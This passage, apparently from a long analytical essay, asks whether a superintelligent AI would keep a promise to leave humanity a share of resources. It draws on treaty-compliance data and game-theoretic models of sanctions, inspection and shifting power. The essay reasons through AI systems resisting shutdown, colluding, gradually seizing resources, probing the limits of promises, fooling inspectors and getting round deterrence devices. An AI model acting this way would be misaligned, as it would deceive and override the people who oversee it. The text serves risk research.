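Humans might also punish a breach themselves. The economist Henry A. Thompson models this in *Some economics of artificial superintelligence*, starting with a simple case. An AI wants people's zinc and can buy it or steal it. If it steals, the people decide whether to impose a sanction, such as a fine or a cap on its electricity. The AI does best if it steals and goes unpunished, and worst if it steals and is punished, so the threat of a sanction works only if people would carry it out after a theft. If they would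 lose 5 from a theft and 3 from imposing a sanction, they will impose it, and the AI, foreseeing this, buys the zinc. If they would lose 8 from imposing the sanction, they will put up with the theft, and the AI steals.

Thompson accepts that sanctions fail against an AI that can evade or undo them. His model also implies that people would let small thefts pass, which is a serious weakness if the promise has no end date. An AI that took 1% of humanity's remaining share each year might never provoke a response, but after a century people would have little more than a third of what it promised them.

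Courts could take over some of the punishment. Salib and Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) argues that present law pushes humans and AIs into a Prisoner's Dilemma. AI companies own their systems and have good reason to shut down or reprogram any whose goals differ from theirs, since a replacement with closer goals would be worth more. The AI has good reason to resist, and each side does best by disabling the other first. The threat of legal penalties would add little deterrence, because the AI already expects to be shut down. Granting it a right not to be shut down wouldn't help much either, because humans can't credibly promise to respect that right as AIs become more capable.

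Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue. An AI could, for example, sell people a cancer cure in return for computing power. Over time, billions of small trades could be worth far more to both sides than a fight that ended them. In the formula, trade raises c without raising p. With b = 10 and p = 5.9, an extra 2 per period from trade lifts c from 6 to 8 and cuts the threshold from 0.98 to 0.49. This effect doesn't require a court strong enough to prevent a war.

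Repeated dealings can hold an AI to an agreement only if it keeps gaining from trade. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that a party can gain from trade even if it is better at everything. An AI's time is valuable, so it may do better to leave some tasks to people and concentrate on those where its lead is greatest. This is a good reason to expect gains from trade as long as people keep their resources, but it doesn't show that the AI would gain more by trading with people than by taking what they own. If people occupy land and use energy worth 100 to the AI, and sell it work worth 5, it gains 5 from trade and 100 from seizure, minus whatever it uses up or loses in the seizure.

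Salib and Goldstein do not claim that a court could enforce a general promise of peace. Such a contract would be too large for ordinary legal process, and after a breach there might be nobody left to sue. The promise in the running example has the same problem, because a court that ordered a superintelligence to hand back humanity's share would need some way to make it obey.

Their article is about human-level AI. Goldstein's own paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), more explicitly excludes systems dramatically stronger than humans. He says that as the gap in power grows, the stronger side loses less from conflict, until strategic models apply no better than they do to people who step on ant-hills. Legal rights might therefore help keep the peace while AIs are roughly as powerful as humans, but that would be little evidence about whether a superintelligence would keep a promise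 it had made during that time.

### Rival superintelligences

Thompson goes on to consider AIs that humans can't punish. In his next model, several equally strong AIs each control an area, and none can steal in another's. People can move some of their production from one area to another. The local AI can take everything at once, or it can skim, which means taking little enough that people stay. If it takes everything, they leave for good. Let S be what it gets from taking everything, T what it gets each period from skimming, and s what it gets each period after people have left. It skims when

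δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

This is the earlier condition with different letters, so the threshold is again 0.5 when S = 10, T = 6 and s = 2. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which AIs compete for people by stealing less from them.

The model assumes that the rivals are about equally strong, that people can escape, that at least one rival would take less than the local AI would, and that the AIs don't collude. Collusion is a current concern in research on cooperation between programs, and *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) discusses agents that might collude to pursue objectives that conflict with human preferences. Most importantly, the model assumes that the AIs want what people produce. If they don't, the local AI loses nothing when people leave, so s rises to T and the threshold rises to 1.

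Thompson then considers a single dominant AI with no rivals. It may still tax people instead of taking everything they have, because people who lose everything produce less afterward. The condition for taxing is the same as for skimming, and he thinks an AI with no natural lifespan would probably be patient enough to meet it. He warns that designing AIs to care only about the short term could make them more predatory. Finally, he considers an AI with a single chance to take from people. People could produce only enough to live on until the AI paid them in advance for more. The AI would pay if it valued the delayed benefit of trade at least as much as ignoring them. He concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who have no credible sanction and no way out.

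The reasoning is sound if the AI wants human output, but his conclusion depends on that condition more than he suggests. A superintelligence that could make its own zinc might still want the land people live on. Taking the land would leave it better off in every later period, and in that case patience makes seizure more attractive, as the earlier example showed. Thompson discusses an AI that doesn't need human goods, and suggests that people could pay it to limit the harm it does as a side effect. But they could do that only if they had something it wanted and couldn't take.

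Even when these incentives work, they don't produce much promise-keeping. In Thompson's models of rival and dominant AIs, the AI never trades fairly with people, because it always gains more by taking from them. It leaves them enough to keep them productive, which may be well below the share it promised. A treaty scholar would record that shortfall as a violation, even though the outcome is much better than extinction. Thompson suggests that an AI might put a hard cap on what it takes to give people more reason to produce, which is the closest the AI comes to keeping a promise. Some rulers limited their own powers for this reason. But people would respond to the cap only if they believed the AI would keep to it, and Thompson doesn't explain how the AI would convince them.

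### Limits that both sides can see

Punishment also depends on being able to tell when a breach has happened. Goldstein makes a related point using a game in which each side chooses between limited and total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If they choose differently, the side that chose total war gets 0.3 and the other gets nothing. Both do best when both hold back, but a side should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 50% chance that its opponent will.

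Goldstein, following the economist Thomas Schelling, argues that focal points help states reach this level of confidence. Focal points are conspicuous lines that each side expects the other to notice, such as a shoreline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. These limits usually work because they apply to both sides. For example, a state that spares its enemy's cities can hope that the enemy will spare its own.

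Tit for tat, the strategy of answering each act in kind, may be hard to follow with AIs, because they may have no cities or civilians and their data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests two ways to make an equivalent response possible. People could give AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica. Or they could publish a list, based on a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard, that pairs each human city with a computing cluster people would destroy if AIs destroyed the city.

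A clear boundary would help with part of the AI's promise. A fixed share of resources could follow a visible line, such as the surface of the Earth, and any crossing would be an obvious breach. Self-government has no such line. An AI could move from answering officials' questions to drafting their laws and then to choosing which officials advance, with no step that everyone would recognise as the breach. Even a clear line deters an AI only if it expects a response to crossing it. Szilard's list would not deter a superintelligence whose clusters people could no longer reach.

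### Commitment by inspection

All the mechanisms so far punish a breach after it happens. A different approach is to examine the other party beforehand and cooperate only if it is going to keep its word. This could work even in the last round, because it needs no later punishment.

Game theorists have studied this idea with programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma once. The simplest one cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. When two copies play, neither owner gains by switching to a program that defects, because the other program would detect the change and defect too. But adding a harmless comment to one program's code is enough to make the other defect, as *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out.

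*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a more flexible program called FairBot. FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. Otherwise it defects. If the proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

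It isn't obvious what two FairBots would do when they met. Each seems to be waiting for proof that the other will go first, and if each tried to simulate the other, the simulations would never end. A result in logic called Löb's theorem settles the matter. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Because of how the programs work, B is true if A is provable, and A is true if B is provable. A proof of "A and B" would prove each part, and so would make both true. The system of proof can follow this argument itself, so it can prove that

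if "A and B" is provable, then A and B are true.

By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove a statement of this form can also prove the statement inside it. The system therefore proves that A and B are true, both searches succeed, and the two programs cooperate, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. The result also holds for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed length, as long as the limit is high enough.

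To use this method on a superintelligence, people would have to play FairBot's role, releasing an AI only if they could show that it would keep its promise afterward. An AI that wanted to be released would then have a reason to be the kind that keeps its word. But people would also have to be ready to refuse. Barasz and colleagues describe a second program, PrudentBot, that checks how its opponent would treat a program that always defects. As a result, it cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everybody. A developer so worried about competitors that it would release any AI would fail that check, and a superintelligence that reasoned like PrudentBot would break its agreement with that developer.

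These results are about simplified programs, and analyzing an opponent's code has worked less well in practice. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), code analysis proved so fragile in a 2013 open-source Prisoner's Dilemma tournament that the top finishers ignored their opponents' code. Language models now do better in some settings. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) describes models that wrote programs for such games and developed ways of reading and adapting to each other's code. But short game programs are much easier to read than the language models that wrote them.

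### Can humans read an AI well enough?

Yudkowsky and Soares, whose research institute developed FairBot, think that superintelligences might use such methods with one another but that humans could not take part. People would have to work out what superintelligence a young AI would become and how that system would decide, not just whether the young AI sincerely meant its promise. The AI could offer them tools for this, but a weak AI might be mistaken about its own future, and a strong one might be able to fool them.

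This objection is powerful, but it doesn't require inspection to be perfect. Suppose people release an AI only if it passes an inspection, which catches a fraction d of the AIs that would break their promise and wrongly rejects a fraction f of those that would keep it. A rejected AI gets nothing. If the promise is to leave humanity a tenth of all resources, a promise-keeper expects 0.9 × (1 − f) and a promise-breaker expects 1 − d. Keeping the promise pays at least as well when

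(1 − d)/(1 − f) ≤ 0.9.

With no false alarms, inspectors need to catch only 10% of promise-breakers. If they wrongly reject 20% of promise-keepers, they need to catch 28%. A smaller promised share would lower both figures. But if inspectors can't tell the two kinds apart, they reject both at the same rate (d = f), and inspection gives the AI no reason to keep its word, however high that rate is. The calculation also assumes that an AI that passes can't change its mind later. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people could tell the two kinds apart and that a young AI's commitments would survive its growth, so the calculation narrows the disagreement but doesn't answer their doubts.

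*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* reviews several ways to make inspection easier, though it mostly concerns commitments between AIs rather than to humans. An AI might redesign itself to be easier to inspect so that others would trade with it more willingly. The post notes that the AI could still secretly change something in its surroundings before the redesign. Several AIs might also build a more capable arbitrator to check their commitments, or rely on chains of trust, in which A trusts C because A trusts B and B can inspect C. For humans, B would have to be an AI that they already had good reason to trust and that could understand a system approaching superintelligence. Establishing trust in B may be easier than establishing it in C directly if B is simpler or people have studied it for longer.

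Another reader's comment on the post suggests testing an AI's behaviour instead of reading its mind. One AI could observe how a copy of another behaves in invented situations, including some in which betrayal would benefit it. People could do something similar with an AI at an early stage of development. The results would be informative about the system tested, provided it didn't recognise the tests, but less informative about a successor with abilities and options that the tests hadn't covered.

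The post also considers automatic mechanisms, such as the systems the Soviet Union is thought to have built to launch a nuclear counterattack with little human involvement. Such a device can be simple enough for everyone to understand, and it could in principle still punish a breach after people had lost the power to. But simple triggers work badly for complicated agreements, and unforeseen events such as odd weather have nearly set off nuclear weapons. A superintelligence would also have a strong reason to look for a way around the device before breaking its promise.

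States can inspect one another's missiles and reactors, but no government can examine how another country's future leaders will make decisions. If people learned to verify what a superintelligence would do by inspecting it, it might keep its promises far more reliably than states do. The treaty record offers no evidence about this effect, because states have no close equivalent to that kind of inspection.

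## Is a superintelligence the same kind of party as a state?

The models of repeated play treat a state as a single player with one set of payoffs. Real states consist of ministries, legislatures, courts and voters, and how those parts work together partly determines whether a state keeps its treaties. A superintelligence might have no such parts, in which case some of the causes of states' compliance rates would be missing.

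### What holds a state to a treaty from inside

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives a well-known account of these internal pressures. It argues that states generally tend to comply with their treaties, but it doesn't claim to have measured this tendency. The legal scholar Louis Henkin had written that nearly all nations meet nearly all their obligations nearly all the time. Chayes and Chayes know of no evidence for this and doubt that anyone could easily collect it, because it is unclear what to count. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait, but it continuously respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia. The AI's promise to leave humanity its share also applies every day, so it is similarly unclear how to count compliance with it.

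States comply with treaties partly because reconsidering them takes effort. Officials can't keep recalculating whether every treaty still serves the national interest, so they follow the rules unless something important changes. An official who proposes an outright violation also has to persuade colleagues who comply by default. A superintelligence would probably lack this support for compliance, since it could constantly recheck all its promises with almost no effort. Training might give it something like a habit of keeping its word, but the habit would need some basis other than saving effort.

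Negotiation also builds support for a treaty before anyone signs it. The State Department drafted the American position for the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, and the Commerce and Energy departments, the Environmental Protection Agency, NASA and several other bodies had to clear it. Many of the agencies that could have obstructed the treaty had thus helped to shape it. Officials who negotiate a treaty may also have to run it. In the first decade of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, many of the people at its meetings had drafted its rules, so a violation would have embarrassed them personally.

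Treaties become domestic law in the United States and many other countries, so opponents of a violation can appeal to legal duty. However, an American appeals court said in *Diggs v. Shultz* (1972) that Congress could denounce a treaty if it saw fit and that the other branches could do nothing about it. Voters may also add some pressure. *Reneging on alliances* (Xu, Quek and Souva, 2023) cites earlier research suggesting that democratic leaders who break alliance treaties suffer a backlash at home. A superintelligence that answered to no court and no electorate would face neither pressure.

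### Breaches without a decision to cheat

Chayes and Chayes think that states seldom break treaties deliberately, and that apparent violations more often come from ambiguous wording, a lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. For example, four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half of the member states had fully reported their annual use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, as required. Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't report it without technical help. A state that has agreed to cut pollution also needs time to pass laws, write regulations and get power companies and drivers to change, so an early count of breaches will include some that later disappear.

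It can be harder to tell whether a party is cheating when a treaty's terms are ambiguous. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to place early-warning radars along the edge of their territory, facing outward. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably still the edge. The United States did not react, and the Soviet Union later built a radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The Soviet government eventually admitted that this one broke the treaty. Some observers suspected that it had used the earlier radars to test what the United States would tolerate. A superintelligence that had promised to let people govern themselves could test the limits of its promise in the same way, and it would probably be much better than any government at finding interpretations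 that suited it.

The evidence that deliberate breaches are rare is thin. Chayes and Chayes rely mainly on general familiarity with foreign affairs, though they also cite a survey by the political scientist Robert Keohane. He found only forty interesting cases in two hundred years of American foreign relations in which the government seriously considered whether to keep an inconvenient commitment. This may be because American governments seldom think of breaking their word or because, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would argue, their treaties seldom require anything inconvenient.

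Even so, we need to separate inability from choice. Let u be the chance that a party can't do what it promised, and v the chance that a party that could do it decides not to. The compliance rate is then

(1 − u)(1 − v).

As an invented example, if a state is unable to comply 15% of the time (u = 0.15) and chooses to cheat 12% of the time when it is able to comply (v = 0.12), it complies about 75% of the time. A superintelligence that is always able to comply and chooses to cheat at the same 12% rate would comply 88% of the time. It could choose to cheat about twice as often and still match the state's compliance rate.

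How much this gain matters depends on what the AI has promised. Greater ability would help greatly with a promise to cure diseases. But a promise to leave humanity's share alone is a promise to refrain, and Chayes and Chayes point out that any state, however poor, can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Even a state would rarely lack the ability to keep such a promise, so a superintelligence's greater ability would prevent few breaches. Whether it kept the promise would depend almost entirely on v.

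### Do domestic institutions explain compliance?

If domestic institutions are a major reason states comply, democracies should be the most reliable states, because their courts, legislatures and voters constrain leaders the most. Leeds's finding that nondemocratic states were more likely to violate their wartime commitments fits this view. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch argued the opposite in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies* (2004). Democracies change leaders often, so the coalition that made an alliance may no longer be in power when an ally asks for help. Gartzke and Gleditsch also reported evidence that democracies were less likely than other states to fight alongside their allies.

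*Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences* (Nieman and Gibler 2023) attributes the apparent reliability of democracies to their location. Democracies cluster in peaceful regions such as Western Europe, where states seldom need to call on an alliance and so seldom break one. Peace may also help to produce democracy, because a state without threatening neighbours can spend less on its army and spread power more widely. When regime type and the threat environment were modelled together, using data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001, only the threat environment explained reliability. A 2019 draft of the article (Gibler and Nieman 2019) reported that alliances meant to deter an attack were particularly unreliable.

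Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose all states honor 95% of their alliances in peaceful regions and 60% in dangerous ones. If 80% of democracies' alliances are in peaceful regions, but only 30% of other states' alliances are, democracies will honor 88% overall and other states 70.5%. The gap is 17.5 percentage points even though institutions make no difference in this example.

This explanation works less well for Leeds's result. She counted only alliances that a war had tested, so democracies can't have looked more reliable just because their alliances were tested less often, though their tests may have been easier. Both findings could also be right, since one concerns how alliances end and the other whether allies fight when war comes.

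If Nieman and Gibler are right, an AI's lack of courts and elections is a weaker reason to expect it to break its word. But they compared states that had different institutions, and even the autocracies had ministries, officials and written procedures. Their finding therefore doesn't show that a party with no such institutions would comply as well as a state. The bureaucratic routines that Chayes and Chayes describe exist in both democracies and autocracies, so they could matter a great deal to compliance even if regime type doesn't.

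### Three pictures of the AI

The number of these internal causes that a superintelligence would lack depends on whether the party to the agreement is one unified agent, a population of copies and variants, or an organisation that still contains people. The alliance data include none of these, so we have to infer from the causes that operate in states how the compliance rate would change.

A unified agent has one set of aims and acts on them consistently. It would avoid the accidental breaches that happen when an election brings an agreement's opponents to power or a faction breaks the agreement without the leader's knowledge. But it would also have nobody inside it to object if it decided to cheat. Its compliance rate could therefore be higher or lower than that of states, depending on its aims and what it would gain by cheating.

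The AI's record would probably be more extreme than a state's, since an agent that decides the same way every time will tend either to keep its promise on every occasion or to break it as soon as it benefits from doing so. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that the AI will always keep its promise should give the promise at least a 75% chance of lasting fifty years. If the AI instead had an independent 75% chance of complying each year, the promise would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of lasting that long.

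If there are many copies and variants, the risk of breach depends heavily on whether one of them can break the promise alone. If a thousand systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of seizing some of humanity's resources in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is about 63%. The AI side would then resemble a government that has promised to reduce sulphur dioxide and must control what drivers and power companies do. Incapacity would again be a cause of breach, because even systems that tried to keep the agreement might fail to restrain the others.

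If a breach requires several systems to cooperate, variety protects people instead. Three independent systems that each favour a breach with probability one half will all favour it only one time in eight. Exact copies offer much less protection because they would tend to reach the same conclusion from the same information, so the chance stays near one half. For a promise not to take things, the danger from a single rogue system probably matters more. We should therefore expect a group of varied systems to commit breaches more often than a unified agent with the same average tendency to cheat, though some breaches may be smaller if the other systems step in.

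An organisation that still contains people is the most like a state. It might be a company or a government in which AI systems do most of the work while people keep the legal authority. Courts can punish those people, officials can refuse to sign, and employees can warn outsiders. It would also have a state's weaknesses, including rivalries and changes of leadership. Treaty compliance rates between states are a more reasonable starting point for this kind of organisation than for a unified agent or a population of copies, as long as the people can still stop the AI.

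Internal checks can also be hard for outsiders to trust. When the Reagan administration wanted to test space-based missile defences, it created a legal unit in the Defense Department to make sure each test complied with the ABM treaty. According to Chayes and Chayes, the administration applied the unit's rules conscientiously. But the rules were secret, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and they relied on design details that outsiders couldn't necessarily observe. People reviewing a superintelligence's plans would be in a worse position than the unit's own lawyers, because they might need the AI to explain the plans. If they approved whatever it recommended, the organisation would behave like a unified agent despite the human review.

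### Does a promise bind a successor?

International law treats the state as the party to a treaty, so a new government normally inherits the old one's obligations, even after a revolution. The Bolsheviks rejected this principle in early 1918, when they repudiated the tsarist governments' foreign debts. Many of the creditors were French savers who had bought Russian bonds. They had a legal claim, but no court could make the new government pay.

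Ordinary changes of leadership can matter too. In *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, Leeds and Mattes (2022) argue that a new leader supported by different social groups may change foreign policy. In democracies, the rules for choosing leaders and making policy limit such changes. Similarly, Rosendorff and Smith (2015) found that a change of leader in an autocracy greatly increased the risk of a dispute at the World Trade Organization, but a change in a democracy did not.

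The nearest equivalent, for an AI, of a leader with different supporters is a successor with different aims. Developers might retrain the AI and, intentionally or not, remove whatever made it keep its promise. The AI might rewrite itself, with no constitution to limit the changes. It might also keep its aims but become capable enough to see new ways to pursue them.

Yudkowsky and Soares, in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubt that a superintelligence would keep a promise it made when it was a weaker AI. They imagine an AI whose developers know that a reckless competitor is two months away from building a superintelligence that would destroy both humanity and the AI. The AI has a strong reason to make a deal and may sincerely mean to keep it. But once it becomes a superintelligence, it could decide that the commitment was foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest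 thinking of the weaker and smarter AIs as different people. They compare the weaker AI's promise, with some caution, to one made at the age of four, which most adults don't feel obliged to keep.

The comparison with a child is only partly convincing. We excuse adults from promises they made at four largely because four-year-olds don't understand what they are agreeing to. An AI that had understood the terms and became a superintelligence only because people kept their side would have a weaker excuse. But this concerns what the successor ought to do, while Yudkowsky and Soares are predicting what it would do.

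Nicholas II did not choose the Bolsheviks, but an AI that designs its own successor can try to build its promises into that successor. It could also use the redesign to drop a promise it doesn't want to keep. Even a sincere AI might fail to preserve a promise, and it might revise itself far more often than states change governments. If a promise has a 95% chance of surviving each revision, it has only about a 36% chance of surviving twenty.

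That figure assumes that the AI never gets better at preserving its commitments. If the risk of losing the promise starts at 5% and halves with each revision, the promise has about a 90% chance of surviving however many revisions follow. So a person who trusts the first version also needs a reason to think that this risk falls quickly enough.

*The Impact of Leadership Turnover and Domestic Institutions on International Cooperation* models a policy in which foreign states refuse to cooperate with a leader who has cheated for as long as that leader stays in office. In the model, citizens then remove the leader if doing so isn't too difficult. People could treat versions of an AI similarly while they still controlled which versions ran. Once they had lost that control, a superintelligence might offer to retire the version that had broken the promise, but this would do people little good unless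 it also returned what that version had taken.

The comparison with 1918 does not extend to power. Soviet Russia came out of the revolution and civil war poorer than the empire it replaced, and it still needed foreign trade. A superintelligent successor may need nothing from the people to whom the AI made its promise. An agreement could say that it binds every retrained, copied or self-designed successor, so that everyone would know which party had broken it. But French bondholders also knew who had broken their agreement, and they did not recover most of what they claimed. Russia agreed to pay France $400 million in the 1990s, a small fraction of those claims, when it wanted to borrow abroad again.

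## Can rates from unequal states be extended to a superintelligence?

The treaty record includes promises that strong states made to much weaker ones. Leeds found that major powers broke their wartime commitments more often than other states, which suggests that compliance may fall as the gap in power widens. One could try to measure that decline among states and extrapolate it to a superintelligence.

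But a large gap in power is different from a growing one. If one state has always been a hundred times as strong as its neighbour, their treaty already reflects this, and the balance is the same when its obligations come due as when they signed it. In the running example, the balance reverses between the signing and the time the obligations come due.

### Why a rising party's promise is hard to believe

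Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), considers two states that repeatedly divide something valuable. War is costly, so there is always some division that both prefer to fighting. If one state is growing stronger, however, it will later be able to demand more, and no outside authority can hold it to the terms it accepted when it was weak. The other state foresees this and may attack while its odds are still good, because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. This can happen even if each side knows exactly what the other wants and the declining state doesn't suspect its rival of greed or of planning an invasion.

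Suppose people and an AI share resources that yield 1 unit a year, and both value each year's yield at 0.9 times the previous year's, so the whole stream is worth 10 units. A war would destroy a fifth of it. People would have an 80% chance of winning a war this year but only a 10% chance from next year on.

1. Fighting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 10 = 6.4 to people and 0.2 × 0.8 × 10 = 1.6 to the AI.
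2. A permanent deal that gave people 0.7 a year would be worth 7 to them and 3 to the AI, so both would prefer it to war.
3. By next year, the AI could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 from fighting, so it would no longer settle for 3.
4. The most it can credibly offer people today is this year's entire yield (1) plus whatever it wouldn't claim next year (10 − 7.2 = 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today).
5. That comes to 3.52, which is less than 6.4, so people fight, even though both sides would have preferred the deal in step 2.

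Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Let V be the value of everything the parties are dividing, F what the rising party could secure by fighting now, F′ what it could secure by fighting next period, and D what the declining party could secure by fighting now. Bargaining breaks down when

δF′ − F > V − (F + D),

where δ is the discount factor. The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side is what the parties save by not fighting. In the example, the shift is 4.88 and the saving is 2.

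Whether the condition is met depends on how fast the gap grows from one period to the next. If the AI's chance of winning rose by only five percentage points a year, it would climb from 20% to 90% in fourteen years without ever meeting the condition. Both sides would prefer peace throughout, but they might not keep to the original deal. Each year the AI could demand slightly better terms, and people would accept them because fighting would be worse. By the end, people might get 0.08 a year instead of the 0.7 in the original deal. A compliance rate might not reflect this loss at all, because people who agreed to each change would have no violation to report.

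Fearon's main historical example is Germany's fear of Russia before the First World War. German leaders thought Russian power was growing dangerously, and Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid an attack. Fearon thinks such a promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it wasn't worth proposing. He doesn't claim that this problem alone caused the war, because German leaders seem to have hoped that Russia would back down in July 1914, but the problem may have made them more willing to risk war. Goldstein gives a more recent case, Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, which aimed to prevent a shift in power.

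Sometimes a concession shifts the balance of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns doubted Stalin would stop there. The running example has the same problem, since people let the AI become powerful in exchange for its promise. Goldstein notes that this makes it hard to find a compromise over an AI's right to improve itself, because allowing limited self-improvement also allows a limited shift in power.

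Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which the parties never fight as long as each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly. A sudden jump in the odds can cause a war, though Powell finds that the jump has to be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of what the parties are fighting over. Goldstein expects AI to cause such jumps, because new abilities can appear abruptly during training and AI systems may speed up their own development. Fearon also observes that a rising state may have reason to limit its own growth to avoid an attack. An AI could do the same by accepting a cap on its capabilities, but such a cap would prevent it from becoming superintelligent.

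A rising party also has good reason to behave well while it is rising. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the standard models predict rising states won't start wars, because peace lets them keep growing. This is another reason to give an AI's early compliance little weight. Suppose we think an AI is equally likely to remain trustworthy or to cheat once it is strong enough. If the trustworthy kind keeps each early promise 99% of the time and the other kind 95% of the time, ten kept promises in a row should raise our confidence in the AI only from 50% to about 60%. Some rising states do fight early, and Monteiro and Debs cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War, so a few bad AIs might reveal themselves, but it would be unwise to count on that.

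### What leverage can hold an AI to

Powell's condition concerns how quickly power shifts. Mohseni models what the parties can agree on at each level of AI capability, including after people have lost most of their power. His model uses four main quantities:

- The AI's independence, θ, is the fraction of its full productivity that it could keep without human help. It is 0 if the AI depends on people completely and 1 if it doesn't need them at all.
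- The cost humans can impose, γ, is the output the AI would lose if bargaining broke down, as a fraction of what it could produce with all resources at full productivity.
- The share humans need to be as well off as before AI, xₕ, is 1/s in the computations described earlier, where s is the productivity of resources in human hands.
- The AI's degree of care, α, is the weight it puts on human welfare relative to its own goal, from 0 to 1.

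Take an AI with no care for humans (α = 0) that can produce κ units of output with all the resources. If it leaves people a share x, large enough to keep their labour and institutions going, it produces κ(1 − x). If bargaining breaks down, it produces κ(θ − γ). It prefers the agreement when 1 − x is greater than θ − γ. An agreement that leaves people better off than before AI is therefore possible only if

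xₕ < 1 − θ + γ.

The part of the AI's productivity that depends on people, plus the damage people could do, must exceed the share people need. If the AI is fully independent (θ = 1), the condition becomes xₕ < γ, and people have to rely entirely on the threat of damage.

Suppose AI has made human resources three times as productive, so that people need a third of them. If θ is 0.5 and γ is 0.1, an uncaring AI would give up as much as 60% to avoid a breakdown, so there is room for a good agreement. If θ rises to 0.9 and γ falls to 0.01, the AI would give up only 11%, which leaves no room for a good agreement.

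Mohseni measures people's position against their lives before AI, but we can make the same comparison for a promised share. An uncaring AI that had promised people a tenth of all resources would do better to keep that promise than to seize everything, as long as θ − γ was below 0.9. Once the AI was fully independent, keeping the promise would be the better choice only if people could destroy more than a tenth of its output.

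The condition does not include κ, so an AI a million times as productive would be just as willing to leave people their share if θ and γ stayed the same. Capability still matters because Mohseni assumes that a more capable AI is more independent and that the damage people can do is smaller relative to its output. For example, damage worth 50 units is half the output of an AI that produces 100 units, but only 1/20,000 of the output of one that produces a million.

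When the condition is met, a good agreement is possible, but the AI may not accept it. Mohseni also shows that an uncaring AI with overwhelming bargaining power may pay people only enough to keep them working, or what they could get if talks failed, whichever is more. That may be less than they had before AI, even if the AI needs them completely. When he tried 16,384 combinations of parameters with γ set to 0, an agreement that benefited both sides was possible in 62%, but the parties reached one in only 37%. He warns that these figures depend on the ranges he chose and are not probabilities.

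If people have no leverage at all, the AI has to care about them. As its bargaining power approaches the maximum, the degree of care it needs is

α = κ / (κ + u′),

where u′ is how much people would gain from a little more resources when they already have the share xₕ. With s = 10, u′ is about 3.7, so the AI needs a degree of care of about 0.96 when κ is 100 and more than 0.999 when κ is 10,000. The exact values depend on the units in which one measures the two sides' payoffs. The rise toward 1 does not, but it does require what Mohseni calls insatiable goals, meaning that as the AI becomes more capable, extra resources become ever more valuable to it relative to their value to people. An AI with goals it could satisfy would need less care, and whether people might become cheap enough for such an AI to keep is a separate argument.

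### When humans can refuse to continue

Mohseni applies the commitment problem to AI with a two-period model. People and the AI first reach an agreement under current conditions. People can then halt the transition to a more capable AI and keep the first agreement, or let the transition continue and bargain again later, when the AI may be more independent and have more bargaining power. They halt if they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the first. If a given level of later AI independence and bargaining power would make them halt, so would any higher level at which the two sides could still reach an agreement.

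Halting can be a loss for both sides, because a more capable AI might produce enough to make everyone better off. If the AI could bind itself in the first period to a particular later share, people would halt only when no later share would leave both sides better off than halting. This result assumes that a binding promise is available. Mohseni observes that a commitment device would have to constrain an AI that might eventually outthink whoever or whatever enforced it.

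Enough care for people would also solve the problem, but a moderate amount can make it worse. In Mohseni's worked example, the later AI is fifty times as capable as the earlier one. If the AI has no care for people, they halt inefficiently in 65% of the later situations he considers. That share rises to 86% when the AI's degree of care is 0.8, then falls to 43% at 0.99 and to zero at 0.998 or higher. At 0.8, the AI gives people all the resources in the first period, so they have more to lose by continuing.

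This adds to the selection effect in the treaty record. A state may refuse to sign if it expects a rising rival to exploit a concession, so the record would tend to leave out the agreements with the worst commitment problems.

Mohseni's results are theoretical. He presents no data on how often anybody kept an agreement, and his computations test the model against itself. He assumes rather than shows that greater capability makes an AI more independent, strengthens its bargaining position, makes conflict more harmful to people and makes the damage people can do relatively smaller. Greater independence seems likely if AI and robots learn to do everything people do, including making chips, although he acknowledges that new tasks for people might keep appearing. The relative decline in the damage people can do is less certain, because it depends on what they build. For example, a device that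 could destroy half of whatever the AI had would keep γ at one half however capable the AI became.

### Three curves through the same data

Extending a trend from unequal states to a superintelligence is risky. Suppose, with invented numbers, that states keep 75% of their promises to equals and 65% of their promises to states one-hundredth as strong. We want to know how often a party would keep its promises to one that is a millionth as strong.

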